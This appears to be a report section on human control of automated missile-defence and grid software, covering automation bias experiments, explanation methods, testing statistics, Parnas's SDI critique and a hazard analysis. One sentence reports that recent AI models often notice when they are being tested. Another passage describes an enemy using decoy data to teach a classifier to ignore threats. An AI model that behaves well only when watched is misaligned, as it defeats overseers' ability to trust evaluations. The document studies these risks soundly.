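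People take longer to intervene in more complex situations. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Some people need far more time than the average, so a system designed around the average would not give them enough. People react faster but less well when deadlines are short, but drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms.

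These figures probably understate how much time a missile crew or grid operator needs. A driver can see the road and has usually driven for years, while an operator has to interpret symbols for distant objects. The 1.8 seconds per track in the workload example is about as long as a driver needs just to start braking.

### Alternatives to approving each action

If people cannot judge every action, they can set the conditions under which the software acts. The captain of an Aegis ship already does this by activating doctrine statements written beforehand.

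A commander can also limit the area, the time and the number of shots. For example, the commander might let the software fire at most ten interceptors in the next five minutes, and only at missiles from one region. If the software mistook a cloud of debris for 40 missiles, it would waste ten interceptors and then stop. It would also stop after ten in a real attack by 40 missiles, so someone would have to be able to raise the limit within seconds. A grid operator could similarly let software switch equipment only at named substations, and only a few times an hour.

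Another option is for the crew to approve a whole response plan. A crew facing 100 tracks could then spend the full minute on one decision. But the crew would see a summary, which might hide a warhead that the software had labelled as a decoy. New launches would also change the plan, so the system would need a rule for when the crew must approve it again.

The safest arrangement is to automate only what people can undo. Switzerland's Optimizer Autopilot buys balancing energy by itself, and automatic reserves can usually cover its mistakes. Operators could also undo the automatic connection of shunt reactors, which Spain lacked in 2025, by disconnecting them. Some actions are reversible only in calm conditions. Operators can normally reconnect a line within minutes, but disconnecting it during a heavy overload could start a cascade.

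In missile defence, the reversible steps include alerting crews, pointing radars and preparing interceptors. A launch would be partly reversible if the crew could reliably disable the interceptor in flight. The crew could then also use the 45 to 75 seconds of flight to decide whether to disable it. Launching before deciding would waste interceptors on false alarms, and a rival that detected the launch might react before the flight ended.

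### Do rules set in advance count as human control?

Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that people can control Golden Dome's space-based weapons through rules written and rehearsed in advance. They point out that nuclear command has dealt with questions of delegated authority through doctrine and law for 70 years. Power grids are an even simpler precedent, because engineers choose a relay's settings and nobody expects an operator to approve each disconnection.

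Rules can also reflect better judgement than a rushed approval. Officials who spend months on a rule can consult lawyers, run simulated attacks and argue about hard cases, while an officer with 30 seconds to decide has no time for any of this. Named officials can also take responsibility for a rule.

The main objection is that nobody can foresee every situation. The rules for Iberian load shedding in 2025, for example, did not cover high voltage. Bainbridge argued that written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, so operators have to fill the gaps. In the boost phase, they may not have time to do that. An enemy can also look for the gaps deliberately.

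The comparison with nuclear command is weaker than it looks, because nuclear doctrine largely settles who may order a launch, and a person still gives the order. A rule for automatic interceptors would replace that person's order. Laws also rely on people to interpret them in unusual cases, whereas software applies its rule regardless.

Machine learning strengthens this objection. Officials could approve a precise-sounding rule, such as "Fire at any intercontinental missile heading for the United States", without knowing what it would cover, because a learned classifier would determine which objects count as missiles. An Aegis captain can at least read the speed and direction that trigger a doctrine statement.

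Rules set in advance give people control only to the extent that the people writing them can predict what the system will do. Engineers can usually predict how a relay will behave from its settings, but they can predict what a learned classifier will do only in conditions similar to those in which they have tested it. Limits on time and the number of shots are valuable because they still work when the people who wrote the rules have misjudged the situation.

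Even a limit of one shot may be too high if the target could be a rival's satellite launch. Bainbridge thought that failures which unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that nobody should build the system if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

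## Can operators judge a recommendation they cannot inspect?

Operators can judge a recommendation they cannot inspect if they have another way to check it. A grid operator can usually simulate a switching action before carrying it out, but an air-defence crew cannot simulate whether an aircraft is friendly. In experiments on identifying aircraft, military cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. The researchers labelled some of the advice "AI", but no model produced it, and they decided at random whether it would be right. The military systems compared below follow fixed rules. Most of the limited evidence about working AI tools comes from utilities.

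### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot find out why it produced an output. One source of opacity is a model whose reasoning nobody can read. For example, a neural network that classifies radar tracks combines its inputs using thousands or millions of learned numbers, none of which has to correspond to anything an officer would recognise.

Researchers disagree about how readable such networks are. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who helped develop the black-box view, now thinks most of a network's neurons are readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this. Even if Cammarata is right, a crew with ten seconds to decide has no time to study neurons. Readable neurons would instead help engineers who test the model beforehand and investigators afterwards.

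A system can also have too many interacting parts to follow, even if each part is simple. In 2009 ice disrupted the speed measurements on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot shut off. The pilots then received so many warnings that they did not recognise a stall, and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) blame a combination of human error and poor design. A fuller explanation of each warning would have given the pilots even more to read, when they needed to know which warning mattered.

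AI adds to this complexity. In *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, Dvorackova (2026) points out that an AI system's behaviour depends on its data, configuration and policies, and on a model that may give different outputs for the same input.

Finally, someone may know how a system works but not tell the people who use it. Boeing added software called MCAS to keep its 737 Max stable in flight, but did not properly explain the change to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS followed fixed rules, so Boeing could have explained it in the manual. Users of AI services can also lack information that the seller has. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot discusses hiring, credit and customer-service decisions in the European Union, and warns that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

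Better explanation methods could help with unreadable models, but they would do much less about tangled systems or secrecy. A tangled system needs fewer parts, or a display that puts the important information first. Secrecy ends when a vendor hands over its documents or a government clears someone to read them. In missile defence some secrecy is justified, because an explanation of how the software separates warheads from decoys would also help an enemy build better decoys. A government can clear its own crews to see such an explanation but may refuse to show it to allies or outside reviewers.

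### How 9,000 people took advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice they cannot inspect. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Russia and six American allies in Europe, Asia and Oceania. The samples were representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

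Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by checking features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds with feedback. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 seconds, or 7 in the harder ones, and some features were partly or completely hidden.

After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

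Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. To see whether experience with AI mattered, Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and use of AI into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent for people with a little more background, and fell to 16 per cent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot are better at judging when to use it.

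This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since about half the recommendations were right. Participants were also barely better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from anyone who might know better. The fall at the top of the index also depends on relatively few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

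Among participants who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at changes that either corrected a mistake or created one. The share that were corrections rose from about 50 per cent for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people choose which advice to take, as well as how much to take.

Participants followed a human adviser more often than an AI when both had been thoroughly tested, but followed the AI more often when both were still in training. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

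### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer.

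| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice (all rounds) | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right AI advice (share of easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how persuasive wrong advice was. The study counted 1,592 civilian rounds, which is close to the 1,560 easier rounds (702 × 5 × 4/9) in which civilians should have received AI advice, whether right or wrong. The percentages therefore seem to include rounds with no wrong advice to follow. The estimates in the last row cover only rounds with wrong advice, and adjust for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets still did much better than the civilians, but they accepted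 about one wrong recommendation in 12.

The figures for right advice are harder to accept. Only about half the recommendations were right, so if cadets had rejected right advice in 44 per cent of all rounds, they would have rejected almost nine in ten of the right recommendations. More probably, the figure includes many rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The study is therefore good evidence about accepting wrong advice but weak evidence about rejecting right advice.

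The cadets' behaviour looks more like judgement than greater stubbornness, because they changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Stubbornness would also have worked well in this test, because a cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time had nothing to gain from an adviser who was right half the time. If the adviser had been right 95 per cent of the time, a cadet who never listened would have made more than four times as many mistakes as one who always did.

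Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed it. They were also students, and a mistake had no consequences for them.

The study's design probably made automation bias less likely than in a control room. Participants answered before they saw the advice, so they had already examined the aircraft and had a view to defend, whereas a Patriot crew sees the software's label immediately. The test also did not cover failures to act when a machine gives no warning, which was the main problem with FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003.

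### What training and doctrine change

In their CSET report, Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis. The two services have run these similar automated defences for decades, but with different attitudes to the software.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and training relied on rote drills. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, however, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The CSET report quotes a researcher who calls a semi-automatic system run by badly trained staff "de facto a fully automated system".

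The Navy puts more weight on human judgement. Several sailors help identify each track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and recommended sending aircraft to investigate any contact that did not reply. If time was short, though, it told crews to "assume that the contact is an enemy". Treating a missing reply as hostile made a fault in the equipment more dangerous.

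CSET uses the Vincennes as an example of too little trust in a machine, and writes that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and climbing. The Pentagon's investigation clearly supports the claim that it was climbing, but the evidence about its identity was mixed because one console had also registered a military IFF reply.

A month after CSET published its comparison, USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet. The Navy had warned its crews about faulty IFF for decades, but despite these general warnings, the sailors on watch did not know that theirs had failed that night. Doctrine may therefore change which mistakes crews make more than it reduces how many they make. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few failures in two services with different missions, and nobody has published how often each service's crews were right.

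Lauren Kahn, an author of all three studies, is more optimistic about what organisations can do. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security", but that militaries are unusually able to shape how their people use machines through testing, doctrine and training. The essay gives the example of F/A-18 launches from aircraft carriers, during which the Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick because the computer flies the launch more reliably. That is sensible for a narrow task that the Navy repeats constantly, but officers have no comparable record of performance to rely on when a missile classifier faces a new decoy.

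### What an explanation has to do

Suppose an officer identifies 77 per cent of tracks correctly, as the cadets did in practice, and an AI identifies 90 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, 1,000 tracks divide as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 693 | 77 |
| Officer wrong | 207 | 23 |

An officer gets 770 tracks right without the AI and 900 by always following it. The officer could reach 977 by following the AI in the 207 cases where only the AI is right and overruling it in the 77 cases where only the officer is right. A useful explanation must help the officer tell these cases apart. If it makes the AI equally convincing in both, the officer cannot do better than by always following the AI. An experiment that measures only trust or acceptance therefore cannot show whether an explanation improves decisions.

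**Feature importance** shows how much each input contributed to an output. **Counterfactuals** show which changes to the inputs would have produced a different output. A simple formula shows the difference between them:

threat score = 0.4 × fast + 0.3 × descending − 0.5 × friendly IFF reply

Each input is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the software labels a track hostile if the score is at least 0.5. A fast, descending aircraft that sends no IFF reply scores 0.7. The simplest kind of feature importance attributes 0.4 of this to speed, 0.3 to the descent and nothing to IFF. The counterfactuals are more informative because they show that either a friendly reply (score 0.2) or the absence of a descent (score 0.4) would have removed the hostile label.

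On the Gettysburg, a counterfactual of this kind could have shown the crew that the label depended on an IFF system that was not working properly. On the Vincennes, it could have prompted someone to check whether the airliner was really descending. Both benefits depend on someone reading the explanation in time to act on it. A real classifier may have thousands of inputs, so the explanation would be simplified and could leave out the input that mattered.

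**Confidence estimates** show operators the software's calculated probability that a recommendation is right. They are useful only if they match results. If a grid tool gives 200 recommendations with 90 per cent confidence, about 180 should be right. If only 150 are, operators should discount its confidence. A utility could collect 200 cases fairly quickly, but a missile defence would have to use simulated attacks, and its estimates could be badly wrong against decoys that the simulations did not include.

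The West Point results suggest that trained people respond to information about reliability, since the cadets relied more on advisers that had been thoroughly tested. But this information described the adviser in general, so it could not help the cadets identify which recommendations were wrong.

Kahn and colleagues also summarise a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti of research on automation bias. The most effective designs encourage people to question the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This is a serious problem for air defence, because a display must be simple for a crew to read it in seconds, and a complete one would take too long to understand.

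A simpler method is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. This takes time, but it gives them a reason to look at the evidence. Grid operators could do it when they plan the next day's switching, but a Patriot crew with less than ten seconds would not have time.

### Checking the action instead of the reasoning

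A grid operator can often judge a recommendation without knowing why the software made it, because a conventional power-flow program can calculate what the action would do. Suppose a model recommends dividing the busbar in the two-line example. The program would show that this relieves the overload on line A, but also that the city would need 150 MW of reserve in case a line failed.

This check works equally well whether the recommendation comes from a neural network, a search program or a colleague. It also meets the condition for a useful explanation, because it gives different results for safe and unsafe recommendations. If the model instead recommended switching off line A, the program would show 300 MW on line B and the operator would reject the advice.

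The simulation may confirm bad advice if it shares the AI's mistake, for example because both rely on the same faulty meter. A program that calculates only line loads will also miss voltage problems like those that caused the Iberian blackout. The simulation tests only the action the software proposes, so it does not reveal a better one.

Inspection findings are even simpler to check. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports that an industry panel considered explanations especially important when AI finds a possible defect, because utilities need to understand the finding before they send a crew. If the software marks a crack on a photograph, an engineer can look at the crack and judge the claim without understanding how the software found it.

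An air-defence crew can simulate whether an interceptor would reach an aircraft, but more computing will not reveal who is on board. For that, the crew needs separate evidence, such as an IFF reply, a radio call, a flight schedule or a report from another aircraft, any of which can be missing or wrong. A better explanation of the classifier would help the crew know which evidence to look for, but would not supply it.

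| | Switching action on a grid | Identity of an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator needs to know | Will the grid be safe afterwards? | Is it friendly? |
| Best check | Power-flow simulation | Independent evidence |
| When the check misleads | Wrong measurements or missing physics | Silent, faulty or misread IFF |
| Can the operator reverse a mistake? | Often | Usually not after launch |

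Grid operators are therefore better placed to use advice they cannot inspect, provided they run the simulation. The aircraft experiments cannot show how often operators would run it, because the participants had no such tool. Operators who have seen a model pass the check a thousand times may start to skip it. The control software could prevent this by running the simulation automatically and displaying only the actions that pass.

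### Could a utility find out what its AI did?

Checking a recommendation beforehand is different from reconstructing it afterwards. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports an expert's view, given in October 2026, that few utilities could work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's opinion, but the article also reports that AI outputs that nobody can audit are limiting wider use.

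Another article in Utility Dive, a trade publication, describes the problem in cybersecurity. Suppose a monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool reduces them to 500 alerts. The utility then needs to be able to show why the tool dismissed the other 9,500, which most utilities cannot do, according to the article.

Reviewers can check a sample of the tool's decisions instead of relying on an explanation. If they examine n random dismissals and find no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean checks, that limit is 1 per cent, which still allows 95 wrongly dismissed events a day. To show that the tool wrongly dismisses fewer than one event a day, they would have to check about 28,500 dismissals, or three days' worth, without finding a mistake. Sampling can therefore show that a tool is usually right, but it is poor at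 finding a rare and serious failure. It also works only if the utility keeps the events that the tool dismissed.

Good records would show what the system used and what it did, which were the expert's first two questions. EPRI describes data lineage, a record of where data came from and what happened to it, as an important prerequisite for trustworthy AI. For a switching recommendation, a utility would also need to save the grid model, the software version and settings, the recommendation itself and the operator's response. The utility could not rely on rerunning the software because, as Dvorackova explains, the model may not give the same output twice.

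Even perfect records of a neural network's inputs and outputs do not explain why it made a recommendation. Investigators could apply the counterfactual method after the event, changing one input at a time to see when the recommendation changes. For a learned model, this would be the nearest equivalent to reading Patriot's code, which is how investigators found the cause of the Dhahran failure. It may be impossible if the vendor controls the model and has since replaced it.

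On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days. The order starts an inquiry and does not present findings, although the headline of *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit. Utilities will have to report twice a year and state whether each tool uses conventional machine learning or generative AI, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026).

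The commission's concerns include invented outputs, poor transparency, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities must also disclose their policies for using AI, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The uses reported so far include predicting outages and electricity use, analysing drone images of vegetation, inspecting equipment and serving customers. None of these involves operating switches, so for now an unexplained mistake is more likely to cause a wasted inspection or a poor forecast than a blackout.

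The order defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue goals set by people. That could include conventional optimisation programs as well as learned models. The broad definition is useful because a utility cannot avoid reporting a tool by calling it ordinary software. But an inventory shows only where a utility uses AI. If it lists a tool that dismisses security alerts, regulators will still need to examine the dismissed alerts to find out whether the tool was right.

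## Can these systems be tested before they are needed?

A grid company can test an AI tool on years of recorded events, then let it advise on the live grid without controlling anything. But nobody can rehearse a large missile attack on the United States, so confidence in missile defence depends on a few live intercepts, simulations and, for regional systems, recent wars. As far as public records show, most of this evidence concerns interceptors and fixed-rule software rather than machine learning.

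### Parnas's argument

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon's programme to develop one became known as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent years on software for military aircraft, joined its panel on battle management computing and resigned in June 1985. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that nobody would ever have good grounds to trust the software. He had not opposed earlier defence projects, and he based his case on six features of this one:

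1. Nobody can know the properties of the enemy's missiles and decoys for certain before the battle.
2. The enemy may destroy or jam any part of the system, so nobody can predict which parts will be working.
3. No test can reproduce the real conditions.
4. The war would end too soon for people to intervene or for programmers to correct mistakes.
5. The computers have to meet strict deadlines under a workload that nobody can predict.
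6. The software has to connect many sensors and weapons, each with its own large program that may change independently.

Parnas thought that software becomes reliable mainly through use and correction. He described programmers who flew to Navy ships by helicopter to fix faults, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. Programmers would have no such opportunity to correct a defence against nuclear missiles.

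His argument also depends on a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If a slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly more, an engineer who has tested two loads can be fairly confident about the loads in between. In software, a tiny change in the input can send the program down a different branch, so success on two inputs does not guarantee success on a third. Similarly, a small change in a radar image can switch a neural network's classification of an object between "decoy" and "warhead".

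Parnas expected little help from AI, which in 1985 often meant rules copied from human experts. Much of his criticism does not apply to machine learning. But he also asked whether any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, and that question is still relevant. A learned classifier does not need a human expert, but it does need correctly labelled examples, which are scarce for an enemy's real decoys.

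### Which replies work for Golden Dome?

*Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that "no law of computer science" prevents the verification of even the most complex programs. That is correct, and computers can now check far larger proofs than Parnas thought realistic. But a proof only shows that a program matches its specification. Better proof software does not resolve Parnas's deeper objection that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons.

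The Eastport Study Group, a panel from industry, government and universities, recommended developing the battle management and the architecture of the whole defence together. Engineers can then divide the defence into groups of sensors and weapons that can each fight alone, which makes each group easier to test. Parnas debated the software with computer scientist Charles Seitz the same year, and Bowyer (2002) used their exchange in teaching material that also considered newer missile defences.

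Decentralisation helps only if the groups fail independently. Suppose ten groups each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in an attack. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than three groups fail is about 1.3 per cent. But if all ten use the same classifier, a decoy that fools one could fool them all, and the chance of losing all ten at once could be 10 per cent.

Golden Dome seems to be moving away from weapons that can operate independently. Guetlein told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that American weapons abroad have to work when disconnected from the larger network, but that this "is not the way we need to defend the United States". He wants to network and automate them at home. He also said the architecture is modular, so the programme can switch to another technology if a component is late. Modularity makes components easier to replace, but it does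 not mean that each can work without the others.

A third reply is to deploy the system gradually and learn from use. Collins (2026), the director of the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the agency plans to deliver Golden Dome's capabilities in phases and to offer test opportunities at least every quarter. He also described analysing combat data from the Middle East and sending software updates to ships and batteries there. Parnas's premise that nobody can correct the software during a war therefore fails for a regional war that lasts weeks, but still holds for a nuclear attack that lasts under an hour.

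| Parnas's premise | Does it hold for Golden Dome? |
|---|---|
| Unknown missiles and decoys | Yes. Collins says defenders must assume that missiles can manoeuvre throughout their flight |
| Unpredictable loss of equipment | Yes, although extra layers provide some slack |
| No realistic test | Largely. Some components have worked in wars, but the whole system has not |
| No time for corrections | Yes in a nuclear attack, no in a long conventional war |
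| Unpredictable workload | Partly. Computers are much faster, but attackers can send more objects |
| Many separately changing programs | Yes. Several military services and many companies are involved |

The disagreement about SDI continued after Parnas. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body that served Congress, found a significant probability that the software would cause a catastrophic failure. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, rejects the office's claims about the software and its communications. No full system was ever built that could settle the question.

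### How many successful trials are enough?

Let p be the chance that the software fails in any one attack. The chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough successes that a system with failure rate p would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of achieving them:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

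| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the last number to about 4,700. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. A hundred flights against the same target on the same path would test a classifier little better than one flight. After a software update, testers should, strictly speaking, restart the count unless they can show that the update did not affect the behaviour they are testing.

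A defence can fire several interceptors at each missile, so an individual interceptor does not have to work 999 times in 1,000. The battle management software needs to be more reliable than the interceptors, because one mistake in it can affect every shot.

### The American intercept record

The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) counts 92 successes in 112 attempts to ram a target between 2001 and August 2021. These include tests of Patriot's ramming interceptor. The agency also gives separate results for three systems, including THAAD, which intercepts missiles near the end of their flight:

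| System | Successes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-based Midcourse Defense (since 1999) | 12 | 19 |
| Aegis (including interceptors that explode near the target) | 44 | 55 |
| THAAD | 16 | 16 |

Even THAAD's perfect test record shows only that its failure rate is probably below 17 per cent. The homeland system's 12 successes are consistent with a true success rate of between 38 and 84 per cent. Both calculations treat the tests as repetitions of one experiment, although the equipment and the tests changed over the years.

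The homeland total also depends on what the agency counts. In 2004 an interceptor failed to launch in a test where interception was not an objective, and in 2006 an interceptor hit its target in another such test. The agency reaches its total of 19 only by excluding the failure, including the hit, and counting two interceptors launched together in 2019 as separate successes.

Most of the explained failures had little to do with battle management. In the homeland tests, a sensor's cooling malfunctioned, a silo arm did not retract, and the kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster three times. The agency attributes only one failure, in the 2004 flight, to a software configuration. It attributes two of Aegis's 11 failures to operator error. The test record is therefore better evidence of whether an interceptor can hit a target than of whether software can find 30 warheads among 300 objects.

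Missile defence tests have been less varied than real attacks could be. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the Pentagon test office's review of fiscal year 2025, concludes that the system can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. It adds that tests have included only a limited variety of realistic countermeasures and attack sizes, and that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate one new capability rather than to be realistic. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson has described a better aim for Golden Dome's tests, "to learn where failure is" (DefenseScoop, August 2026).

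More live tests would help, but reaching 3,000 would take 750 years at four intercepts a year. Defense Daily's *GAO* (2020) reports that the agency carried out only 37 per cent of its planned tests on time over the previous decade. A later flight, described in Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Agency Tests GMD Ability to Engage More Rapidly*, showed that the homeland system could engage missiles sooner, but a few such successes hardly change these calculations.

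Wars have provided many more trials of regional defences. According to Collins, Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles in April 2024 and more than 200 that October. DOT&E calls the agency's analysis of real events "highly valuable" for improving software and planning tests. But missiles fired in one barrage are not independent trials. DOT&E also says it has no access to the Army's data on Patriot's performance, although Ukraine has used Patriot against Russian attacks.

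### What simulation can and cannot prove

A computer can run 3,000 simulated attacks quickly, but that only shows how often the software fails in the simulator. Suppose it fails in 0.1 per cent of simulated attacks. Suppose also that 5 per cent of real attacks include a kind of decoy that the simulator leaves out, and that the software fails in half of those. Then:

real failure rate = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 2.6 per cent

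That is 26 times the simulated rate, and running another million simulations would not reveal the difference. An enemy also chooses its decoys deliberately. If it discovers that this decoy works, it can use it in every attack, and the failure rate rises to 50 per cent.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has reported since 2021 that adversaries develop threats faster than the Missile Defense Agency develops test targets and simulated missiles. In 2025 there was still no independently accredited model of Patriot. The models of debris from earlier intercepts also lacked validation, although software has to find the remaining warheads among that debris. The agency had been building a detailed digital simulation of the whole defence, but it removed the funding in 2024 and had not restored it by the end of fiscal year 2025. DOT&E says that nobody can fully assess the defence's effectiveness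 without such a tool.

Gaps in testing may persist in newer weapons. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) found that the Missile Defense Agency was testing its next homeland interceptor with simulations that did not fully represent how the military would use it.

One partial remedy is to vary the simulated threat systematically. Engineers can change a decoy's size, temperature and spin until the classifier fails, rather than testing three known decoys. They can then look for the same weakness in flight tests. DOT&E recommends this approach, which will find more failures than a fixed set of targets, but only those related to the properties engineers thought to vary.

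Machine learning makes these gaps harder to notice, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers outside its training conditions. ARI, an American policy group, gives the example of a model trained on aerial images of Houston and then used to interpret images of Germany or Russia. In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require AI suppliers to demonstrate robustness before they win a contract, and to list the training data and known failure modes. Such a list would help testers choose difficult cases, but it would omit failures nobody had found. Recent general-purpose AI models often pick up signs that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

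### Testing on a grid that runs every day

An AI tool that recommends switching actions every five minutes would produce 3,000 recommendations in about ten days. But two recommendations five minutes apart concern almost the same grid, so they are far from independent. If testers count each day as one trial, they need more than eight years to reach 3,000 trials. If they count only major storms, at ten a year, they need 300 years. The grid's large supply of test data therefore helps mainly with ordinary conditions, and testers still have to look for rare ones deliberately.

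Replaying recorded events helps engineers test a grid-control tool before it is needed. They give the tool the data in the order it originally arrived, with the same late, missing and wrong measurements. They then record the tool's advice and use a power-flow program to calculate the likely result of following it. A replay of the blackout of 14 August 2003, for example, could test whether a tool detects that FirstEnergy's alarm log had stopped while measurements kept arriving.

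Engineers can test a tool by replaying past events, but if it recommends something the operators did not do, they need a simulator to estimate what would have happened next. They can compare a grid simulator with real measurements every day. Missile defence engineers can make this comparison for simulations of their own radars, but rarely for simulations of an enemy's decoys.

The next step is an advisory trial, in which the tool receives live data but cannot act. Operators can work without seeing its advice, so it does not influence them, and engineers compare the two sets of decisions afterwards. The trial also tests the data connections, which a replay may bypass. If the operators do see the advice, the trial can show whether they notice its mistakes.

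Advisory trials do not test how a tool handles the results of its own earlier actions, because each recommendation starts from a grid that human operators have kept safe. A tool that gave good advice for a year might still switch equipment too often once it had control.

### A worked hazard analysis

When testing cannot cover every case, engineers can start from the harm they want to avoid and work backwards to its possible causes. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues did this for AI in air and missile defence in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (2021). They were students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and two of them worked for the Missile Defense Agency. They examined hypothetical systems, so their report does not show how often real ones fail.

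Researchers first divided an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and checking whether the target was destroyed. They then wrote three scenarios. In one, a crew distrusts the AI's advice about an incoming nuclear missile. In another, AI systems at two levels of command disagree about whether to deal with bombers or cruise missiles first. In the third, a warship's AI has detected many harmless swarms of surveillance drones and does not recognise a smaller, hostile swarm as a threat, and the drones attack.

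For the ship, the analysis works as follows:

1. The harm is a successful attack on the ship.
2. Two hazards could lead to it. The AI could misidentify the drones, or it could identify them correctly and recommend an ineffective response.
3. Possible causes include outdated data on enemy tactics, lost training data and meaningless patterns that the model has learned. An enemy could also send harmless swarms on purpose to teach the AI to ignore them.
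4. The team rates each cause by likelihood and impact, and combines the two into a low, moderate or high risk.
5. It proposes a remedy and decides when in the system's development to apply it.

A second diagram starts from the opposite mistake, in which the ship attacks harmless drones. This matters because fixing one mistake can make the other more likely. If engineers lowered the threshold for calling a swarm hostile, the ship would be safer from attack but more likely to fire on someone else's surveillance drones.

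Cruz and colleagues list 29 possible failures across the three scenarios. Fourteen of them involve no error in the AI's programming. These include outdated procedures, too little training and a local commander's failure to tell the higher-level AI about a decision. Testing only the model would miss all 14.

The ratings are less useful than the list, because Cruz and colleagues call the risks unquantifiable and base the ratings on their own experience. Their method also comes from a framework for managing security and privacy risks in information systems. One of their remedies, monthly updates to the training data, could backfire. If the new data included the enemy's harmless swarms, each update would further train the system to treat swarms as harmless. It would be better to have people review new data before training, and to add a fixed rule that alerts the crew whenever any swarm comes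 within a set distance.

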